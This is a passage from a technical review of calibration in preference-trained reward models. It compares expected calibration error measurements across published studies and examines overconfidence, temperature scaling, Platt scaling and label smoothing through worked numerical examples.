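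Thies and colleagues measured a different kind of ECE on RewardBench 2, where most prompts have one correct and three incorrect responses. They evaluated the Bradley–Terry models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They excluded two models trained by quantile regression because those models' scores don't translate into probabilities in the same way.

For each prompt, the calculation gives each of the four responses a probability of being the best and a label of 1 if it is the correct one or 0 if not. It then pools the responses and sorts them by probability into ten equal-width bins. This generalises the symmetrised evaluation set, in which each pair is entered in both orders. With only two responses, the probabilities would likewise be p and 1 − p, with opposite labels.

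With four responses, however, the result is no longer the ECE of pairwise win probabilities. Suppose a model always gives its favourite response a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10. The favourite is correct for 55% of prompts, and each of the others for 15%. The same scores then give three different errors:

| Method | Predicted and observed frequency | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all four positions | 0.70 and 0.55 once, 0.10 and 0.15 three times | 0.075 |
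| Use only the favourite | 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.150 |
| Compare the correct response with each of the others | 0.875 and 0.786 for 70% of pairs, 0.50 and 0.50 for the rest | 0.063 |

The pairwise row follows from the model's odds. The model rates its favourite as seven times as likely to be the best as any other response, so it gives the favourite a 0.875 probability of beating each of them. When the favourite is the best response, the model ranks all three pairs correctly. When it isn't, the model gets one pair wrong with a confidence of 0.875, and the other two pairs are ties.

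In this example, the model overrates its favourite by 0.15 and underrates the other three responses by a total of 0.15. Pooling divides the sum of these gaps, 0.30, by four, which gives an ECE of 0.075. With two responses, the same calculation would give 0.15. A pooled ECE on RewardBench 2 can therefore be half the amount by which a model overrates its favourite.

The formula in the paper's appendix raises another problem:

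probability that response i is the best = r_i / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

The Plackett–Luce model requires exp(r_i) in place of each r_i when the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model. The next table compares the results of using r_i and exp(r_i) for the highest-scoring response.

| Scores | Without exponentials | With exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| The same scores plus 10 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
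| The same scores minus 2 | −0.50 | 0.66 |

Without exponentials, the formula depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores and can produce negative probabilities. Thies and colleagues exponentiate the outputs of the Plackett–Luce models they trained themselves, so they probably omitted the exponentials here as shorthand. If their calculation used raw scores, the ECEs would not measure the calibration of the reward models' probabilities. Anyone using the values should check the code first.

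The paper plots the ECEs of only the ten best-calibrated models, so the plot doesn't show how large a typical model's ECE is. But the paper's finding that accurate models tend to be better calibrated is indirect evidence of overconfidence. Suppose two models have a mean confidence of 0.85 on a set of pairs, and their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.65. If they are overconfident in every bin, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.20, so the more accurate model is better calibrated. If their mean confidence were instead 0.60 and they were underconfident in every bin, their ECEs would be 0.20 and 0.05, so the more accurate model would be worse calibrated.

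This reasoning assumes that models differ more in accuracy than in confidence. The correlation could also come from differences in training that improve both accuracy and calibration, so it is only weak evidence.

### Quality tiers and user feedback

The three ECEs quoted earlier from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measure calibration on ratings of single responses, not on preferences between two responses. The paper's models give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. For the calibration test, the paper groups the ratings into bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9), and compares the predictions with tiers that GPT-4o and human annotators had checked. The ECE therefore measures whether responses given an 80% probability of being in a tier belong there 80% of the time.

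| Model | Accuracy reported with ECE | ECE | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% | not listed |
| Trained on preferences | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| Also trained on tier labels | 90.9% | 5.2% | 88.9% |

The two accuracy columns differ so much that the first almost certainly refers to tiers. Training on tier labels unsurprisingly improved the tier predictions, but it slightly reduced accuracy on pairs. The drop in ECE from 10.6% to 5.2% is therefore not evidence that the pairwise probabilities became better calibrated.

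The paper says this training prevents overconfidence, but absolute errors alone can't show that. The paper also doesn't compare the models with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, since its baseline is a language model with no reward training.

Reward models that assign a probability to each possible rating can produce a pairwise probability by adding up the probabilities of all cases in which one response's rating exceeds the other's, but this leaves out ties. If two responses each have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, each wins with probability 0.25 and they tie with probability 0.5. Computing a pairwise ECE would first require dividing the tie probability between the two responses.

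In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also trained a reward model on ordered levels of quality, but took the levels from real conversations with chatbots. They used a language model to classify what users wrote after each response, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. This gave about 186,000 training examples without any preference pairs. The reward model's score is its expected level of user satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4.

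They describe the resulting model as well calibrated, but they rescaled its margins first. On the Normal subset of RM-Bench, they converted each margin to a confidence with

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × margin + b)))

and used half the data to choose a and b. They evaluated calibration on the other half. A good result would show that the margins can be turned into calibrated probabilities for this benchmark, but not that the original margins were calibrated.

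The original margins would probably be underconfident. The larger of the two models ranks 78.4% of these pairs correctly, and a confidence of 0.784 requires a margin of about 1.3. Scores run from 1 to 4, so the typical pair would have to differ by nearly half of the 3-point range. Training doesn't encourage margins this large, because the loss trains the model to predict levels of feedback and never converts a margin into a win probability.

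Peng and colleagues also use a weaker idea of calibration in places. They write that a well-calibrated model's accuracy should correlate positively with its confidence. Reward model B from the first section meets that condition even though it is overconfident.

### Which figures can be compared?

The table lists the published measurements and whether each can be read as an ECE of pairwise win probabilities.

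| Study | Model | Test data and labels | Bins | Result | Direction | Pairwise ECE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 417 million parameters | 50,719 pairs of summaries, human labels | 10 | Described as well calibrated | No clear error | Comparable, but shown as a diagram |
| LeVine and colleagues | Public DeBERTa model | Pairs of summaries, human labels | 10 | 0.145, or 0.108–0.200 with translation | Overconfident on changed responses, probably also on the originals | Yes |
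| Shen and colleagues | Trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench, clear answers | Symmetrised set | 0.183 | Probably overconfident | Yes |
| *RewardUQ* | 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | RewardBench, clear answers | Symmetrised set, number not given | Typically below 0.1 | Small models slightly overconfident when certain | Yes, but averaged over categories and for selected settings |
| Thies and colleagues | Public Bradley–Terry models | RewardBench 2, one correct response in four | 10 | Plotted for the ten best | Not given | No |
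| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | 32 billion parameters | RewardBench, checked quality tiers | 10 | 0.267, 0.106 and 0.052 | Not given | No |
| Peng and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion parameters | Half of RM-Bench Normal, clear answers | Not compared here | Described as well calibrated | Original margins probably underconfident | Only after rescaling |
| Zhou and Biyik | Small networks for simulated robots | Pairs of movements, simulated labels | 10 | Plotted for five methods | Not given | Unclear, because every label is 1 |

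The four results from LeVine and colleagues are the safest to compare with each other, because they use the same model and the same pairs. Gleave and Irving's diagram can be compared with the first of these results, because both studies used human labels from the same collection of summaries. The figure from Shen and colleagues can be compared roughly with those in *RewardUQ*, since both used symmetrised pairs from RewardBench.

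Comparisons between these groups are less informative because the summary labels record raters' choices, while RewardBench labels usually record a clear answer. The ECEs of 0.145 and 0.183 therefore don't show that either model is better calibrated, since each would probably have a different ECE on the other's test set.

Zhou and Biyik tested networks with two layers of 64 units, trained on at most 60 comparisons, and generated the labels from the Bradley–Terry model itself. Even if calculated correctly, their ECEs would be weak evidence about the calibration of language reward models.

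### How general is overconfidence?

Some published results that contain no ECE still reveal the direction of the error. A Brier score above 0.25 is one example. If a model's confidence on a group of pairs is 0.5 + m and its accuracy is 0.5 + k, its Brier score on that group is

0.25 + m² − 2mk

The Brier score for pairs given the same confidence exceeds 0.25 only when that confidence is more than twice as far above 0.5 as the model's accuracy on those pairs. A model with an overall Brier score above 0.25 must therefore be badly overconfident on at least some pairs.

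Three of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested on human preferences, described in the previous section, had Brier scores of 0.267, 0.285 and 0.295. Decomposing the Brier score also gives a lower bound on their calibration errors. On a symmetrised set, the score is 0.25 plus reliability minus resolution, and resolution can't be negative. Reliability was therefore at least 0.017, 0.035 and 0.045, so the root-mean-square gaps between predicted and observed frequencies were at least 0.13, 0.19 and 0.21. Two of these models were trained on majority labels, which call for higher confidence than individual choices do.

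An accuracy below 50% is equally conclusive evidence of overconfidence, because confidence can never be below 0.5. Peng and colleagues list the accuracies of several well-known reward models on multiple benchmarks. These include PPE-P, the human-preference benchmark that Fang and colleagues used, and the Hard subset of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model resists superficial cues such as length and style.

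| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 94.3% | 63.6% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron, Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 93.9% | 64.2% | 47.8% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 93.1% | 62.2% | 49.3% |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 95.1% | 64.2% | 54.0% |

On RM-Bench Hard, the first three models choose the wrong response more than half the time, so their mean confidence must exceed their accuracy. For the larger Skywork model, the difference is at least 0.08 and probably much more.

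This doesn't prove that the model is overconfident on RM-Bench as a whole. Superficial cues favour the wrong response in the Hard subset and the right one in the Easy subset. A model that relies on them can be overconfident on Hard and underconfident on Easy, and the errors can cancel. The larger Skywork model's accuracy is 88.9% on Easy and 71.9% on Normal, and its average over the three subsets is 67.6%.

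The Skywork model's confidence on other data suggests that the errors don't cancel completely. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a Skywork model of the same size averaged a confidence of 0.76 on tied pairs and 0.84 on agreed ones. If its confidence is similar on PPE-P, where its accuracy is 63.6%, it is overconfident there by roughly 0.12 to 0.20. The estimate is rough because the pairs differ and the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

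Underconfidence is more likely on benchmarks with clear answers. A model that is 94.3% accurate needs a mean confidence of 0.943 to be calibrated, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.8. If the larger Skywork model had a mean confidence of 0.80 on every benchmark in the table, it would be underconfident by 0.14 on RewardBench and overconfident by 0.16 on PPE-P and 0.38 on RM-Bench Hard.

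## What causes overconfidence, and does rescaling remove it?

The best-supported cause of overconfidence is that training enlarges margins beyond what raters' choices justify. Dividing every margin by the same constant removes much of this error, but other errors remain, and the right constant differs between test sets.

### Why margins keep growing

The log loss for a correctly ranked pair always falls as its margin grows. When the model treats many similar pairs alike, their labels average out to how often raters prefer the first response, such as 0.75. Training should still stop widening the margins once the win probability matches that frequency. But a large network can also memorise individual pairs. A single pair usually has only one label, so the win probability would have to be 0 or 1 to match it, which no finite margin can produce.

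The table shows the result for a model that has memorised its training pairs and is correct on 75% of new ones. For simplicity, its margins are all the same size.

| Size of margin | Confidence | Log loss, training pairs | Log loss, new pairs | Accuracy, new pairs | ECE, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.287 | 0.562 | 75% | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.655 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 4.4 | 0.99 | 0.012 | 1.112 | 75% | 0.24 |

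Overconfidence can be detected when log loss rises on new pairs while falling on the training pairs. Accuracy on new pairs does not reveal it, because the ranking never changes.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an extreme example in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a reward of 0, so response 1 should beat either of the others 73% of the time. The data compare 1 with 2 a thousand times, but 1 with 3 only once. The fitted probability for the first pair is close to 0.73. For the second pair it is 0 or 1, depending on which response won the only comparison. Most pairs in a reward model's training data are also compared only once. However, a network uses the same parameters for all pairs and can't adjust each margin freely, so the overconfidence is weaker and takes longer to appear.

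Zhu and colleagues also tested language models. They relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a six-billion-parameter reward model, so the labels satisfied the Bradley–Terry assumption by construction. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Log loss on test pairs began to rise after one or two epochs (passes through the training data).

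Developers have seen similar overfitting elsewhere. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that after the first epoch on Anthropic's data, performance kept improving on the training set but levelled off and then fell slightly on the test set. *Command A* (2025), a report from the AI company Cohere, describes reward models that memorised so much that their performance collapsed in a second epoch. These models probably also ranked pairs worse, so the reports don't separate the effect of growing margins from that of worse ranking.

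Longer training doesn't always widen the margin between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. In one experiment in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, training loss fell and scores rose, but the margin hardly changed. Raising both scores equally doesn't affect the loss. However, the loss can fall while the average margin stays the same if the margins become more equal. For example, two pairs with margins of 0 and 2 have an average loss of 0.41, while two pairs with margins of 1 have an average loss of 0.31.

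Larger networks can memorise more, but as the previous section noted, there is little evidence that larger reward models are more overconfident.

### Flipping some of the training labels

Shen and colleagues made training labels less reliable by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. They used four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples: Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF), UltraFeedback, votes from a public chatbot arena (LMSYS) and a safety dataset (SafeRLHF). They then trained four models on each dataset. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy on held-out pairs each model kept when 30% of the training pairs were swapped.

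| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy hardly changes until the flip rate reaches 30–40%. This is roughly true for UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but Llama 2 lost a fifth of its accuracy on HH-RLHF. Llama 2 may have memorised more of the flipped labels than the smaller models did, although its chat version is the same size and lost much less.

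The win probabilities on RewardBench moved towards 0.5 by amounts that varied with the model and dataset. The drop in ECE from 0.183 to 0.086, mentioned earlier, was for the Llama 2 chat model trained on UltraFeedback.

The ECE halved, so the original model's confidences were probably mostly too high. Flipping 30% of labels moves every target frequency 60% of the way towards 0.5, so 0.90 becomes 0.66 by the label-error formula. If a calibrated model learned these targets, it would be underconfident on RewardBench and its ECE would rise. The remaining ECE of 0.086 could be either overconfidence or underconfidence.

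The experiment doesn't show why the original model was overconfident. Its margins may have grown too large in training, or it may have been calibrated on UltraFeedback and become overconfident only on RewardBench's different pairs. Measuring its ECE on held-out UltraFeedback pairs would help distinguish these explanations. Flipping labels is also a poor remedy, because dividing the margins by a constant moves probabilities towards 0.5 without reducing accuracy.

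### When no set of scores fits

A reward model can also be miscalibrated even with unlimited data and no memorisation. In the earlier example, raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C 75% of the time each, so no set of scores fits all three preferences. If the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model with the lowest log loss has a margin of 0.76 for A over B and for B over C, and therefore 1.51 for A over C. Its win probabilities are 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82, so it is underconfident by 0.07 on the first two pairs and overconfident by 0.07 on the third.

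This can happen even if each rater ranks responses consistently, because a single set of scores can't represent several different rankings. The same problem arises if raters' choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as what the user wanted. An ensemble like those in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* can solve the problem because its members can rank the responses differently, but stopping training early doesn't.

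Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report what at first seems to be much greater damage in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They trained a language model to predict which of 12 outcomes would follow when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to the real one. This Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in simulations of the given conditions.

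These are probabilities of outcomes, not win probabilities. Suppose the cube ends up on the left half of the time, on the right the other half, and never in the middle. The middle beats the left whenever the cube ends up on the right, so it wins half of those comparisons. The other pairs are even by the same reasoning. Bradley–Terry training therefore gives every pair the correct win probability, 0.5, even though it wrongly gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. So the paper's main result is not evidence of miscalibrated win probabilities.

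Two other findings are more relevant to reward models. More comparisons didn't remove the error, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per condition and 38 to 43 points with 64 or more. The choice of comparisons also mattered. Most of the outcomes that Shi and colleagues compared came from the model's own predictions, and in 107 of 153 conditions, ranking the outcomes by their best-fitting scores gave a different order from ranking them by their average chance of winning. When no set of scores fits every pair, the best compromise depends on which pairs are in the training data, so a reward model's calibration may change on a test set with a different mix of pairs.

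### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects margins that are all too large or too small by the same factor. It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled pairs that play no part in training or testing.
2. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score to get the margin d.
3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss, −log [1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))].
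4. Divide every margin in the test set by T and compute the ECE as usual.

Listing the preferred response first is harmless in step 2 because log loss is the same in either order. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. No margin changes sign, so the ranking and the accuracy stay the same.

The first step matters because a model may rank all of its memorised training pairs correctly. Lowering the temperature always reduces the log loss on such pairs, so fitting the temperature to them would make an overconfident model even more confident.

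In the earlier example of 200 pairs, the best temperature is about 2. The mean confidences in the five bins become 0.53, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.81, compared with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80. The ECE falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. Real data would be less regular, and sampling noise alone would give an ECE of about 0.06 on 200 new pairs with these confidences.

One temperature is enough here because all the margins were about twice the right size. A single temperature doesn't help the "mixed" model from the table of signed gaps, which was underconfident on close pairs and overconfident on lopsided ones. A temperature of about 1.3 gives that model its lowest log loss but leaves its ECE at about 0.06.

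A single temperature also can't correct opposite errors in different categories. In the earlier example of a model whose confidence is always 0.8, the category with 90% accuracy needs a temperature of 0.63 and the one with 70% accuracy needs 1.64. No temperature can lower confidence below 0.5, so the larger Skywork model would remain overconfident on RM-Bench Hard.

### Adding an intercept

Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one. It multiplies the margin by a, which has the same role as 1/T, and adds an intercept b before applying the logistic function. If the margin is the first response's score minus the second's, a positive b raises the predicted win probability of whichever response comes first. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a response that scores 1.1 higher than the other has a win probability of 0.83 when it comes first but only 0.65 when it comes second.

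The problem is worse if the chosen response always comes first. Every label is then 1, so raising b always lowers the log loss, and the fit drives every probability towards 1. The resulting ECE is close to 0 for any reward model, however bad.

If we predict whether the model is correct from the absolute margin, the order of the two responses doesn't matter. The intercept can then correct errors that a temperature can't. For the mixed model, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 reduce the ECE from 0.06 to about 0.01. However, this curve gives a confidence of about 0.65 when the scores are tied, and it should give 0.5.

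Peng and colleagues fitted this curve to WildReward's margins on half of RM-Bench Normal and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, another public reward model. They define the margin as the difference between the chosen and rejected scores but don't say whether they took its absolute value. They probably did, because they report 87% accuracy for pairs with a margin above 0.2. With signed margins, accuracy on those pairs would be 100%, since a positive margin means the model scored the chosen response higher.

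The same result shows that WildReward's ECE without fitting would be higher. About half the pairs had a margin above 0.2 and overall accuracy was 77–78%, so accuracy on the other half must have been roughly 67–70%. A margin of 0.2 or less implies a confidence of at most 0.55, so the model is underconfident by at least 0.12 on those pairs. They alone would contribute about 0.06 to the ECE.

The ECE after fitting doesn't measure whether the original margins had the right scale. Multiplying all the scores by 10 could greatly change the ECE of the model's own win probabilities, but it wouldn't change the ECE after fitting, because the fitted multiplier a would be ten times smaller.

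### Softer training labels

Developers can also limit margins during training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes label smoothing, which mixes every label with a uniform distribution. For preference pairs, a mixing rate of 0.2 turns labels of 1 and 0 into 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9, so the margin stops growing at 2.2, even for a memorised pair. Flipping 10% of labels at random gives the same loss on average, so Shen and colleagues' experiment was a noisy form of heavy label smoothing.

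*GRAM* (2025) calls label smoothing critical for training its reward models, although earlier results from using it on language models were discouraging. The paper used it to improve generalisation, which is not the same as calibration.

Soft labels differ from pair to pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes them from raters' votes or AI scores, and *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) takes them from graded feedback. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which also trains on the strength of preferences, reports far fewer large-margin errors. Zhu and colleagues instead replaced every label after each epoch with a mixture of 30% old label and 70% the reward model's own predicted probability. Test loss kept falling in the experiments where ordinary training had overfitted.

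*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* measured the effect on calibration, but in classifiers rather than reward models. It compared their predictions with both the majority label and the full distribution of labels from 100 annotators.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE, majority labels | Calibration error, annotator distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.090 |
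| One label per item, then temperature scaling | 76.9% | 0.038 | 0.083 |
| Soft labels | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.031 |

Soft labels cut the error against the annotator distribution by two thirds, while temperature scaling barely changed it. However, soft labels had the highest error when measured against majority labels. Label smoothing didn't make the classifiers' uncertainty follow annotator disagreement more closely. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.45–0.49 with smoothing, 0.49 without it and 0.64 with soft labels.

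### Does a temperature carry over to other pairs?

Research on classifiers suggests that rescaling often doesn't remove overconfidence when the test data differ from the data used for fitting. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) found that the best temperature changes when the test data are much harder than the fitting data, and combined one correction for easy data with another for hard data. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) used data from several domains and got better calibration than existing methods on three benchmarks, including on unfamiliar data.

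The translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues provides enough data to roughly estimate the temperature that reward models need. The table gives an estimate for each case, calculated as if every pair had the mean confidence implied by the published figures.

| Prompts | Responses | Implied mean confidence | Accuracy | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 86.8% | 72.3% | 2.0 |
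| Translated | English | 81.1% | 70.3% | 1.7 |
| English | Translated | 85.7% | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| Translated | Translated | 84.2% | 64.4% | 2.8 |

A temperature of 2.0, fitted on English text, would reduce overconfidence on pairs of translated responses from 0.20 to about 0.05, even though it isn't the best temperature for those pairs.

A temperature fitted on one set of labels can also make calibration worse on another set that measures something different. Suppose, as before, that the larger Skywork model has a confidence of 0.80 on every benchmark. It would need a temperature of about 0.5 on RewardBench, where it is underconfident, and about 2.5 on the human preferences in PPE-P, where it is overconfident. Using the RewardBench temperature on PPE-P would raise its overconfidence from 0.16 to 0.31.
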